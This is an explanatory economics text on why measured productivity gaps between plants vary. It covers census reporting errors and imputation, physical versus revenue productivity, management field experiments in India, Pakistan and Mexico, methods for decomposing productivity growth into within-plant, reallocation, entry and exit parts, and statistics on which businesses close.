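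### Mistakes on the form

In *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, Rotemberg and White (2021) compared the answers US manufacturing plants gave on their census forms with the cleaned data that researchers normally use. For about 80 percent of plants, the cleaning had changed at least one answer or filled in a blank. Some mistakes are easy to spot. For example, the form asks for amounts in thousands of dollars, so a plant that answers in dollars appears to have a thousand times its true sales. The Census Bureau also checks payroll against tax records, and its analysts correct some answers by hand.

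| Average gap in revenue TFP within industries, in log points (ratio in brackets) | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th to 10th percentile, as reported | 156 (4.8) | 168 (5.4) | 236 (10.6) |
| 90th to 10th percentile, cleaned | 73 (2.1) | 80 (2.2) | 75 (2.1) |
| 75th to 25th percentile, as reported | 58 (1.8) | 80 (2.2) | 94 (2.6) |
| 75th to 25th percentile, cleaned | 29 (1.3) | 31 (1.4) | 31 (1.4) |

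Cleaning the data removes about half of the gap in 2002 and two thirds in 2012. The reported figures cover only about half as many plants as the cleaned ones, because TFP can't be calculated for a plant that left a key question blank. But the smaller sample explains little of the difference between the two sets of figures.

The US gaps in the previous section come from cleaned data, so they are free of the crudest errors. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because India's statistical office, according to Rotemberg and White, does not edit its factory survey centrally. The American 90-10 ratios in uncleaned data are about as high as those in Syverson's survey for China and India, so part of the contrast between the countries may come from differences in data processing.

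### Blanks that the statisticians fill in

Data cleaning can also hide real differences. When a bakery leaves out its flour bill, the Census Bureau usually estimates the bill from the bakery's sales, using the industry's typical relationship between materials and sales. Every bakery that skipped the question then appears to use flour with average efficiency.

White, Reiter and Petrin (2016), in *Imputation in U.S. Manufacturing Data and Its Implications for Productivity Dispersion*, found that 79 percent of plants in 2002 and 73 percent in 2007 had at least one figure needed for TFP that was estimated rather than reported by the plant. In the median industry in 2002, the ratio of materials to sales varied a fifth as much among plants with an estimated figure as among plants that had answered.

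White and colleagues tried a method that preserves more of the variation. It groups plants that are similar in sales, employment and other characteristics, then fills each missing answer with that of a randomly chosen plant from the same group. They repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the results. This method widened the measured interquartile gap in revenue TFP in the average industry by 16 log points for 2002 and 12 for 2007. For ready-mixed concrete in 2002, it raised the interquartile ratio from 1.33 to 1.79.

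That may be too large a correction. When White and colleagues replaced the plants' genuine answers with computer draws as well, the ratio for concrete was another 7 percent higher, so the method seems to add some spread. Rotemberg and White tested a related method against tax records for firms with a single plant. Compared with the tax records, labour productivity varied less in the Census Bureau's cleaned data and more in the data from the related method. The true spread is probably between those two estimates, at least for labour productivity.

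The official yearly figures come from a smaller annual survey. Kim, Rotemberg and White (2025), in *Manufacturing Dispersion*, found that this survey contains misreported data too, and that estimates of productivity gaps depend heavily on how the data are cleaned.

### Errors that survive the cleaning

The Census Bureau's checks don't catch mistakes that look plausible. In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020) found a way to detect many such mistakes by following plants over time.

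Suppose a bakery sells $100,000 of bread a year but reports $150,000, because it mistakenly adds the same $50,000 every year. It looks 50 percent more productive than it is. If its inputs and true sales then both grow by 10 percent, its reported sales rise from $150,000 to $160,000, or only 6.7 percent. A bakery that really sold $150,000 would report growth of 10 percent. So if the plants that look most productive also report unusually small increases in sales when their inputs grow, error probably accounts for some of their lead.

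Bils and colleagues found that in the least productive tenth of US plants between 1978 and 2013, a 1 percent increase in inputs went with a 1.05 percent increase in revenue. In the most productive tenth, it went with only a 0.54 percent increase. The corresponding figures for India were 1.09 and 0.88 percent. From these patterns, they estimated that real differences between plants account for 70 to 76 percent of the variance of revenue productivity in India. For the United States, the share was 40 percent in 1978–84 and only 27 percent in 2006–13.

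Because variance is a squared measure, the correction shrinks the gaps proportionally less than it shrinks the variance. If the distribution keeps its shape, removing 73 percent of the variance shrinks a gap in log points by 48 percent. By the same calculation, the correction shrinks US gaps by a little over a third at the start of the period and almost half at the end, but Indian gaps by only about 15 percent. It also removes most of the apparent widening in the United States. Between the first and last periods, the uncorrected variance rose from 0.047 to 0.102, while the corrected variance rose only from about 0.019 to 0.028.

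The method can overstate or understate how much of the gaps is real. It cannot detect the error when a bakery overstates its sales by the same percentage every year, because the error grows with the business. When Bils and colleagues simulated plants resembling the US ones of 2006–13, their method estimated the real share of the variance at 24 percent, although the true share in the simulation was under 2 percent. The method also cannot distinguish errors from overheads. A bakery that needs one manager whatever its size will show uneven growth in sales and inputs even if its records are correct.

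Bils and colleagues measure differences in what an extra dollar of inputs would earn, not differences in efficiency. In their model, an efficient plant expands and cuts its price until its revenue per unit of input is no higher than other plants'. Two plants could therefore earn the same revenue per unit of input even if one produces twice as much from the same materials and labour.

### Prices mistaken for efficiency

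The cleanest way to remove prices from productivity measures is to count physical output, which is possible only where plants make nearly the same thing. Ready-mixed concrete is a good case because it differs little from plant to plant. It is also so expensive to transport that each plant competes mainly with its neighbours, so researchers can compare many separate markets within one industry.

Syverson (2004), in *Market Structure and Productivity*, measured concrete output in cubic yards and still found large productivity gaps between plants, so price differences cannot fully explain the gaps. He then compared areas where construction is dense and builders can choose among many plants with areas where they have few choices. In the denser markets, average productivity was higher, the gaps were narrower and the least productive plants were not as far behind. Clerical errors alone would not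 easily explain this pattern, because there is no obvious reason for them to be rarer among the least productive plants where builders have more choice.

A good part of the measured gap in concrete is nonetheless noise. In *Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry*, Collard-Wexler (2011) first ran an ordinary regression of output on inputs and found a 90-10 ratio of four. He then applied a control function, which uses managers' decisions to separate productivity from noise, on the assumption that managers know more about their plants than the data show. The ratio fell to two, which halves the gap in log points. He also estimated the gap from plant closures, using a model with sunk entry costs and volatile productivity. Unproductive concrete plants close only slightly more often than productive ones, and to fit that pattern, plants in the top fifth had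 to be 1.5 times as productive as those in the bottom fifth.

Taking prices out does not generally make gaps smaller. White and colleagues give figures for makers of cardboard boxes and ice, before their own correction for blanks:

| 75th to 25th percentile ratio | Revenue TFP | Physical TFP | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 2002 | 1.17 | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| Ice, 2002 | 1.48 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| Ice, 2007 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 1.11 |

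Gaps in physical productivity are wider than gaps in revenue productivity in every row, as Foster and colleagues also found in their study of eleven products. Efficient plants tend to charge less, so sales data understate their advantage. The figures for boxes call for some caution, because price here is revenue divided by quantity. If a plant miscounts its boxes, its physical productivity will be wrong and its price will have an equal and opposite error, but its revenue productivity will still be correct. Large gaps in both price and physical productivity, with almost none in revenue productivity, could therefore come from differences in efficiency, from miscounting, or from some plants making bigger boxes.

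### Skilled workers and demanding tasks

Official figures count every hour of work the same, whoever does it. Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested whether the mix of occupations in US factories could help explain productivity gaps. For each plant, they calculated the average wage it would pay if every worker earned the national average for their occupation. Suppose chemists earn $90,000 nationally and machine operators $40,000. A plant with one chemist and four operators scores $50,000, and a plant with five operators scores $40,000, whatever the two actually pay.

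Blackwood and colleagues compared 86 industries between 2000 and 2017. Productivity gaps were wider in industries whose plants differed more on this index, and the relationship was about three times as strong in high-tech manufacturing as elsewhere. They call the evidence suggestive. The study does not match each plant's workers with its own productivity, so it cannot show how much of the gap between two particular plants comes from differences in their staff.

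The TFP formula puts a rough limit on how much of the gap skill can explain, however. Blackwood and colleagues describe one way to include skill, which is to multiply hours by a measure of how effective each hour is. The two plants in the example differ by 22 log points in the index. If labour has a weight of 0.4, as in the earlier bakery example, this adds 9 log points to the first plant's measured TFP. Blackwood and colleagues put the average 90-10 ratio in US manufacturing at 2.9, or 106 log points. With that weight, skill alone could produce a gap of that size only if an hour of work at the better plant were 14 times as effective as an hour at the weaker one. Skill can explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it, unless skilled workers also make better use of machines and materials.

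The part of the productivity gap that worker skill explains matters less for a plant's survival. A plant with less skilled workers usually has a smaller wage bill, so its cost per unit may be no higher than its rival's.

### Surveys of management

Management is another input that factory censuses traditionally left out. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) had interviewers telephone 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the firm tracks performance and what happens to people who miss their targets, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firm was doing. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and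 more likely to survive. Low scores were more common where competition was weak and in family firms that pass control to the eldest son.

The Census Bureau later put similar questions to about 35,000 US plants. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) used the answers and found that management practices account for more than 20 percent of the variation in productivity, at least as much as research spending or workers' education does. Surveys of this kind cannot show whether good management raises productivity or results from it. A firm that makes good money for other reasons can afford better managers and may have more time to keep records.

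### The Indian textile experiment

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment at 17 firms that weave cotton cloth near Mumbai to test whether management raises productivity. Consultants spent a month in each of 20 plants, diagnosing problems and recommending changes. In 14 of the plants, chosen at random, they stayed for another four months to help managers carry out the recommendations. The other six plants were the comparison group.

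The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices, most standard in factories in richer countries. The practices included maintaining looms before they break down, recording defects and their causes, and tracking the yarn in the storeroom. The 14 plants increased their use of these practices by about 38 percentage points, against about 12 in the comparison group. Their productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year as quality improved and stocks of yarn fell. Within three years, the firms that received the full help had opened more new plants than the others.

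A 17 percent gain is 16 log points, only about a tenth of the gap implied by the 90-10 ratio of five that Syverson's survey reports for India. But a few months of advice produced that gain in plants that kept the same owners and largely the same machines and workers.

The owners had passed up these gains mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of the less common practices. Others knew of them but didn't believe they would raise profits, and those who had never recorded defects had no figures to check this against. Competition had not forced owners to adopt the practices, because tariffs kept out foreign cloth and well-managed firms grew slowly. Owners trusted few people outside the family with senior positions, so the number of male relatives available to run plants limited a firm's size.

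*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a return visit to the plants about nine years after the experiment. They had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. But they still used considerably more of them than the comparison plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. In nine years, competition had not spread the better methods far or closed the gap between the plants that used them and those that didn't.

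### The Pakistani football experiment

Some firms don't adopt better methods even when they know about them. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) studied football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, where workers use a metal die to cut pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers designed a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet, then gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms and demonstrated it. The die saved only about 1 percent of costs, but nearly every firm would have gained from using it. Fifteen months later, five of the 35 had adopted it.

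The researchers suspected that the way firms paid their workers discouraged adoption of the new die. Most firms pay cutters by the piece, so cutters gain nothing by saving leather and earn less at first because the die slows them down. Some cutters told the owner that the die didn't work well. In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer at some of these firms about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. The payment was trivial for a firm but significantly increased adoption.

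Replacing the old die with one that wastes less is a small example of conversion, and it stalled even though the new die was free. The people who had to use the new method stood to lose by it, and the owner relied on them for information. These were the obstacles, rather than the technology or the owner's willingness to make money.

### How much of the gap is left

Correcting for survey error narrows the measured gap, while correcting for filled-in blanks widens it. In the cleaned US data, the interquartile gap in revenue TFP is about 30 log points. Adding the 12 to 16 that White and colleagues recover from the blanks gives 42 to 46. Reducing that by the 36 to 48 percent implied by Bils and colleagues leaves 22 to 29 log points, close to the starting figure. A plant at the 75th percentile would still earn 25 to 34 percent more revenue from the same inputs than one at the 25th. The calculation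 is rough because the corrections come from different samples and partly overlap, and simulations by Bils and colleagues suggest the true figure for recent years could be much lower. Gaps in physical efficiency are probably wider. Among concrete plants, the 90-10 ratio is still about two after Collard-Wexler removes the noise.

The field experiments support the view that part of the remainder is real inefficiency, but they do not show how large a part. The Indian firms were volunteers, all wove cloth in one region, and had very few plants. If TFP varied among these plants as much as it does among US plants in the cleaned data, a single comparison of 14 plants with six would have a standard error of about 20 log points, which is larger than the effect. Bloom and colleagues could detect the improvement only because they recorded each plant's output weekly, before and after the change.

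A larger trial in Mexico had similar results. In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018) studied 432 businesses, some of which received a year of consulting. The businesses that received consulting became more productive, and five years later they employed about 50 percent more people than the comparison group. Better management can therefore lead to growth as well as efficiency, at least among small businesses.

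None of these trials could measure how helping some firms affects the rest. A few improved weavers take too few orders from the rest of the Indian textile industry to have a noticeable effect. Closures are also too rare to study on this scale. If 5 percent of firms close each year, a group of 17 will lose fewer than one a year on average, and even a doubling of that rate would be hard to tell from chance.

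## Growth accounting: how much comes from reallocation, entry and exit

Economists estimate how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from improvement within producers and how much from reallocation by splitting the growth between two years into parts, using plant records. They disagree about how to define the parts, so some of the differences between published results come from the definitions rather than from the industries.

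### The standard formula

An industry's productivity, P, is the average productivity of its plants, with each plant's productivity, p, weighted by its share of the industry's output or employment, s. Four more invented bakeries make up a small industry:

| Bakery | Productivity, year 1 | Share, year 1 | Productivity, year 2 | Share, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 50% | 1.05 | 60% |
| B | 0.80 | 30% | 0.80 | 25% |
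| X | 0.60 | 20% | closed | – |
| N | not yet open | – | 0.90 | 15% |

The industry's productivity rises from 0.86 to 0.965, a gain of 0.105. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, divide such a gain into five parts that add up to the total:

| Part | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Within (survivors) | Σ s₁ × (p₂ − p₁) | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Between (survivors) | Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (p₁ − P₁) | 0.10 × 0.14 + (−0.05) × (−0.06) = 0.017 |
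| Cross (survivors) | Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (p₂ − p₁) | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| Entry | Σ s₂ × (p₂ − P₁) | 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.006 |
| Exit | −Σ s₁ × (p₁ − P₁) | −0.20 × (−0.26) = 0.052 |

The within part is what the survivors' own improvements would have added if their shares had not changed. The between part is positive when plants that started above the industry average gain share, as A does here, or when plants that started below it lose share, as B does. The cross part is positive when the plants that improve also gain share. X's closure accounts for half of the total gain, because X was far below average and had a fifth of the market.

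An earlier formula, which Baily and colleagues used, left out the comparison with P₁, so any opening counted as a gain and any closure as a loss, however productive the plant was.

### Other ways to draw the lines

Griliches and Regev, who studied Israeli industry, used averages of the two years in place of first-year values. With a bar for such an average, their formula is:

Change in P = Σ s̄ × (p₂ − p₁) + Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (p̄ − P̄) + Σ s₂ × (p₂ − P̄) − Σ s₁ × (p₁ − P̄)

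The first two sums cover survivors, the third new plants and the fourth closed ones. There is no separate cross part, because the averaging spreads it over the within and between parts. This makes the results less sensitive to mistakes in the data. If A overstates its output in year 2, both its productivity and its share of output look too high. In a method with a separate cross part, this mistake creates a false cross part and makes the within part look less important.

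Olley and Pakes took a different approach and split the level of productivity in a single year:

P = plain average of p + Σ (s − average share) × (p − plain average of p)

The second term, a covariance, is large when the more productive plants have the larger shares. In the example, the plain average rises from 0.80 to 0.917 and the covariance falls from 0.060 to 0.048. The covariance falls, even though A grew, because the bakery that closed, X, was both small and the least productive, so it had added to the covariance while it was open. The fall could therefore be misread as a slight worsening in how the industry allocates its business. This method does not require linking records from one year to the next, but it cannot show what entry and exit contribute.

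Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, extended it to do so. They apply the Olley-Pakes split to survivors only, and then compare new and closed plants with the survivors of the same year:

Change in P = change in survivors' plain average + change in survivors' covariance + s(new) × (P(new) − P(survivors)) in year 2 + s(closed) × (P(survivors) − P(closed)) in year 1

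The same four bakeries then give three sets of results:

| Contribution, in thousandths | Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan | Griliches-Regev | Melitz-Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within | 25.0 | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Between | 17.0 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| Cross | 5.0 | – | – |
| Entry | 6.0 | −1.9 | −11.5 |
| Exit | 52.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Total | 105.0 | 105.0 | 105.0 |

The sign of N's contribution changes because the benchmark changes. N is more productive than the average bakery in year 1 but less productive than A and B together in year 2, so the industry's average in year 2 would have been higher without N.

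Melitz and Polanec use a simple case to explain why they prefer their own benchmarks. Suppose all bakeries are identical, all improve by 10 percent over some period, and new ones of the same quality replace a fifth of them. The industry would have improved by 10 percent without any turnover, but both older formulas would attribute 2 of the 10 percentage points to entry and exit.

### American factories

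Foster and colleagues applied the two older formulas to US manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. TFP in the average industry rose by 10.2 percent over the decade and output per hour by 21.3 percent.

| Percent of growth, 1977–87 | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| TFP, Griliches-Regev | 65 | 10 | – | 25 |
| Output per hour, Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
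| Output per hour, Griliches-Regev | 70 | 0 | – | 30 |

Improvement within surviving plants accounts for the largest part of growth in every row, and net entry accounts for a quarter to a third. The cross part is unstable. Reporting errors can push it up when the weights are shares of output, as they are here for TFP, and down when they are shares of hours. Errors are only part of the explanation. In steel, many plants became more productive while cutting their workforce, and the average steelworker's plant shrank from 7,000 workers in 1980 to 4,000 in 1985. Output per hour in steel rose by 30 percent over the decade, and the cross part was minus 23 percent of that growth.

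The figure for net entry overstates how much the industry gained by replacing bad plants with good ones, even though both formulas give similar results. Plants that closed during the decade had produced 22 percent of output in 1977, and new plants produced 21 percent in 1987. Foster and colleagues note that if plants had opened and closed at random, net entry would still have accounted for about that share of growth. They stress that the actual contribution was larger, which shows that closures were not random, but the difference was only a few percentage points.

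Melitz and Polanec's formula leads to a similar conclusion. The closed plants had been about 4 percent less productive than the survivors in 1977, and the new plants were about 1 percent less productive than the survivors in 1987. With these averages, net entry accounts for roughly 7 percent of TFP growth instead of 26 percent. Because the averages are rounded, the figure could be from 3 to 10 percent.

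The split varies by period and country. In the studies of the United States, Taiwan and Colombia that Foster and colleagues review, the within part ranges from 23 to 100 percent of TFP growth. Even with the steadier Griliches-Regev formula, the within part over five-year periods in US manufacturing ranges from about half in downturns to about 80 percent in upturns.

The data also lack plants' own prices. New plants tend to charge less than established ones, so Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson conclude that studies based on sales understate entry's contribution to productivity growth.

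### Why longer periods make entry and exit look more important

Studies that compare one year with the next usually find that net entry contributes little to productivity growth, while studies that compare years a decade apart find that it contributes a lot. Much of the difference arises because plants that open or close account for a larger share of employment over a longer period. In the US studies that Foster and colleagues review, plants that close within a year have about 2 percent of employment at the start of that year, and plants that open during it have about 1 percent at the end. Over ten years, the shares are 28 and 26 percent.

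New plants also improve as they age. Among US plants that opened between 1972 and 1977 and were still open in 1987, TFP was about 2 percent below that of established plants in 1977 and about 2 percent above it in 1987. In a ten-year comparison from 1977 to 1987, a plant that opened in 1978 counts as an entrant, so its productivity gains from nine years of learning are attributed to entry. Yearly comparisons would count most of those gains as improvement within a surviving plant. New plants that fail quickly don't appear in the ten-year comparison, which makes the remaining entrants look better.

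The choice of benchmark adds to the effect, as Melitz and Polanec show with data on Slovenian manufacturing firms. Value added per worker rose by 50 log points between 1995 and 2000, while the country was recovering from the shock of its market reforms.

| Contribution in log points, 1995–2000 | Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan | Griliches-Regev | Melitz-Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within surviving firms | 31.6 | 30.9 | 32.9 |
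| Shifts between surviving firms, with any cross part | 2.9 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Entry | 9.9 | 4.1 | −2.3 |
| Exit | 6.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |

From 1995 to 1996, the first and third formulas give similar estimates of entry's contribution, at −2.2 and −2.9 log points. Over five years, their estimates differ by 12 log points, because the Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan formula compares the new firms of 2000 with the average firm of 1995. New firms were less productive than survivors at every horizon, but productivity was rising fast in both groups.

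With the Melitz-Polanec formula, net entry accounts for 11 percent of Slovenia's growth rather than 32 percent, and shifts of business between surviving firms account for 24 percent. Improvement within firms accounts for between 61 and 65 percent under all three formulas. Slovenia was then in transition from socialism, when one might expect closures and new firms to have mattered most.

### Shops and garages

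Manufacturing may not be typical. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) found that nearly all the growth in retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed.

Foster and colleagues' 2001 study includes a smaller example, US car repair shops between 1987 and 1992. Output per worker rose by 2.4 percent. Net entry contributed 2.7 percentage points, and the surviving shops as a group made a slightly negative contribution. The shops that closed were about 15 log points less productive than those that survived, and the new ones were about 7 log points less productive. Most of the gain therefore came from the closure of very weak shops, not from outstanding new ones. Most repair shops have fewer than ten employees, and small businesses open and close far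 more often than large ones. They call these results exploratory because few researchers had used the data before.

However, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, an earlier paper on retail, reports that much of the reallocation between shops happened within firms, for example when a chain closed an old shop and opened a better one.

### Improving one's own products or taking over a rival's

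The accounting formulas do not show why a firm grew. It may have improved its own product, or taken a rival's customers by making a better version of the rival's product, which economists call creative destruction. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, tried to separate the two for all private US businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013.

They had no direct record of which products replaced which, so they inferred it from changes in firms' employment. In their model, each firm makes one or more products. If firms could grow only by taking over rivals' products (creative destruction), employment would change in large jumps, because most growing firms would double their number of products and most shrinking firms would lose half of theirs. Employment changes less when a firm improves a product it already makes. Actual job gains and losses include fewer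 extreme changes than creative destruction alone would produce, so the model fits the data best when most innovation comes from firms improving their own products.

Each type of innovation contributes roughly its frequency times the average size of its improvements, and the model assumes that this average is the same for both types. If owners improve 30 percent of products in a period and rivals take over another 10 percent, takeovers supply a quarter of the growth from better products. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that creative destruction supplied about 25 percent of all growth and that most of the rest came from established firms improving their existing products. Creative destruction also became less important between the first and last decades of their data. According to Chicago Booth's *Why ‘Creative Disruption’ Is Overblown*, the study's 2016 version found that new firms displacing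 established ones supplied only 13 percent of growth between 2003 and 2013. These shares depend on the assumption of equal average improvements, so creative destruction could matter more if takeovers usually bring larger improvements.

This study counts a new shop opened by an existing chain as innovation by an established firm, whereas the retail study counts the shop as an entrant. New shops can therefore drive retail growth even if new firms play a modest part in the economy's growth.

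*Innovative Growth Accounting* (Klenow and Li, 2020) gives young firms a larger role. Klenow and Li measure innovation from the plants that firms open and close, those plants' market shares and the growth of surviving plants. Between 1982 and 2013, firms up to five years old accounted for almost half of US growth, three times their share of employment. Large established firms had a quarter of employment but contributed a tenth of growth. Klenow and Li nevertheless agree that most growth came from firms improving their own products.

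### Whether these splits measure a real gain

A more basic objection is that moving workers to a more productive plant does not necessarily raise output. Suppose bakeries East and West each use 100 hours of work. East bakes 30 loaves an hour and West bakes 20, but East's ovens are nearly full, so an extra hour there would add only 10 loaves. West would lose 15 loaves if it used one hour less. Moving one hour from West to East therefore lowers total output by 5 loaves, or 0.025 loaves per hour worked. The Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan formula gives the correct total, but it attributes a gain of 0.05 to shifts between bakeries and a loss of 0.075 to its other two parts. It therefore shows a gain from reallocation, even though moving the hour was the only change and it reduced output.

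In *Measuring Aggregate Productivity Growth Using Plant-Level Data*, Petrin and Levinsohn (2005) therefore define productivity growth as the increase in the value of goods reaching final buyers, with total labour and capital held constant. On this definition, reallocation raises productivity only if inputs move to where an extra unit is worth more. If an extra unit is already worth the same everywhere, small shifts of inputs contribute nothing, even if plants' average productivity differs widely. In Chilean manufacturing data, they found that the two approaches differed most in their estimates of reallocation's share of growth.

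The new definition does not always make reallocation look less important. Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2013) found that the traditional method shows weak or negative growth from labour reallocation in Chile and Colombia. When they valued labour by what an extra unit adds, reallocation contributed positively in both countries and in Slovenia, and improvement within plants mattered less. *The Impact of Plant-Level Resource Reallocations and Technical Progress*, by Petrin, White and Reiter, attributes to reallocation 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points of the 2.2 percent yearly growth in US manufacturing between 1976 and 1996. Reallocation here covers any movement of inputs to more valuable uses, including movement between two efficient plants. The figure therefore does not measure how much business weak plants lost to strong ones, and it need not contradict the finding that improvement within plants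 dominates.

The main reply to the objection is that reallocation matters under every method. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, used newer decompositions based on explicit economic models and found that reallocation contributed significantly in all of them, though by varying amounts. The older formulas are unreliable guides to how much better off a country is because labour moved, but they are still useful for describing whether productive plants gained share and whether the plants that closed were weak.

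### How practices spread without closures

The US manufacturing figures also imply a limit on how fast openings and closures alone can change an industry's practices. Suppose every plant used some costly practice in 1977. If all the survivors kept it and no new plant adopted it, plants using it would still have produced 79 percent of output in 1987. Ordinary turnover would produce this decline of a fifth even if the practice did not put plants at a competitive disadvantage. The plants that closed were only about 4 percent less productive than the others, so low productivity was at most a modest part of the difference between them.

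In both US and Slovenian manufacturing, by contrast, roughly half or more of productivity growth came from producers that stayed open, as they bought equipment, reorganised work or dropped old methods. The accounts do not show which practices they dropped, or whether competition was the reason. But if a costly practice such as human oversight disappeared from a similar industry within a few years, most of the decline would probably come from surviving producers dropping it. In small-shop industries such as car repair, where new and closing businesses account for much more of the change in productivity, turnover could remove the practice sooner.

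## Survival records: which firms close, and what selection acts on

Low productivity accounted for at most a modest part of the difference between the US factories that closed and those that survived. Statistical offices' business registers record when each business opens and closes, so economists can use them to see which kinds close most often. They also need data on prices and output to find out how much efficiency matters, and few data sets contain both.

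### Closure by age

New businesses close far more often than old ones. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows 569,419 US establishments. Within a year, 20.4 percent of them closed. Over the next 22 years, an average of 6.5 percent of the remaining establishments closed each year, and 18 percent of the original group were still open in March 2017. Among private establishments that opened in 2013, the same share, 20.4 percent, closed within a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though in construction it was 24 percent.

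Spain's statistical office, INE (2025), publishes yearly figures that show how the hazard changes with age. For firms that started in 2018:

| Years after opening | Percent still open | Percent that closed during the year, of those open at its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 63.5 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 55.3 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 41.9 | 11.8 |

Jovanovic's model of owners who learn predicts a decline of this kind. But a group's hazard can fall even if no firm's prospects improve. Suppose half of all new bakeries have a 30 percent chance of closing each year and the other half a 5 percent chance. The group loses 17.5 percent of its bakeries in the first year but only 9.5 percent of the remaining ones in the sixth, because most of the high-risk bakeries have already closed.

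Most businesses that close are young and small, so closures affect a smaller share of jobs than of businesses. In March 2025, 11 percent of private US establishments were less than a year old but had only 3 percent of the employees, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*. Establishments that opened before March 1993 were 14 percent of the total and had 38 percent of the employees.

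Some closures depend more on the state of the industry than on the individual business. Of the US mining, oil and gas establishments that opened in 2013, 24.5 percent survived ten years, the lowest rate of any large industry group. Their survival rate fell 15 percentage points between 2015 and 2016, when oil prices were low. A slump like that can close efficient drillers as well as inefficient ones.

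### Closure by size and country

Closure rates in the Spanish figures vary even more with size than with age. In 2023, 7.8 percent of all firms closed, according to INE. The rate was 10.2 percent for firms without employees, 6.0 percent for those with one to four, 1.8 percent in the next size class and 0.6 percent among the largest firms.

Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1989) followed more than 200,000 new factories in *The Growth and Failure of U.S. Manufacturing Plants* and also found that failure rates fell with both size and age. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, showed that age explains much of what people had attributed to size. Small firms appear to grow faster than large ones mainly because many of them are young, and young firms tend either to grow quickly or to close. In the EU, firms still open five years after they started employed 79 percent more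 people than in their first year, according to Eurostat's *Business demography statistics* (2025).

In 2023, 8.5 percent of EU enterprises closed, or 2.8 million out of more than 33 million, according to preliminary Eurostat data reported by Euronews (2025). Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus sees more new businesses than closures in 2023* (2025) gives national rates from 3.4 percent in Greece to 27.5 percent in Estonia. Competition alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Countries probably also differ in how many one-person firms they register and how quickly they remove inactive ones. The average EU service enterprise has only four people working in it, so national closure rates mostly describe very small firms.

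### Listed companies and acquisitions

Companies listed on a stock exchange are much larger, but they also disappear often. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They found a half-life of about ten years, which implies that nearly 7 percent disappeared each year. The rate hardly depended on a company's age or industry.

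The study counts companies that merged or were bought as well as those that closed, while the Spanish and EU figures leave out mergers and acquisitions. Its ten-year half-life for listed companies therefore does not mean that competition destroys half of them in a decade.

### Closure by productivity

Bernard and Jensen report in *The Deaths of Manufacturing Plants* that more than 32 percent of US manufacturing plants shut down in a typical five-year period. Productive plants closed less often, as did plants that were large, old or capital-intensive, paid above-average wages, exported, or made several products. These characteristics tend to occur together, so a simple comparison of productive and unproductive plants overstates how much productivity itself reduces the risk of closure.

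Baily and colleagues followed plants for ten years. Even in a simple comparison, weighted by employment, plants in the least productive fifth were only 1.7 times as likely to close as those in the most productive fifth.

### Eleven products with known prices

Most such studies measure productivity from sales, which don't show whether a plant closed because it was inefficient or because customers would pay little for its product. Foster and colleagues combine efficiency and price in a profitability index, but they could also separate the two because the US census of manufactures records the output of some products in physical units as well as in dollars.

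The sample covers eleven products that differ little from one maker to another: cardboard boxes, white bread, carbon black (a sooty powder used in tyres), roasted coffee, ready-mixed concrete, oak flooring, gasoline, block ice, processed ice, hardwood plywood and raw cane sugar. It includes plants that earned at least half their revenue from the product, except those whose quantities seemed to be the Census Bureau's own estimates. There are about 17,700 observations, each for one plant in one census year between 1977 and 1997. Concrete accounts for 69 percent of them, so results that count all plants equally are mostly about concrete.

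More efficient plants charge lower prices, so sales data understate their productivity advantage. The study's correlations imply that a plant with 10 log points more physical productivity charges almost 4 log points less on average, so its revenue productivity is only about 6 log points higher.

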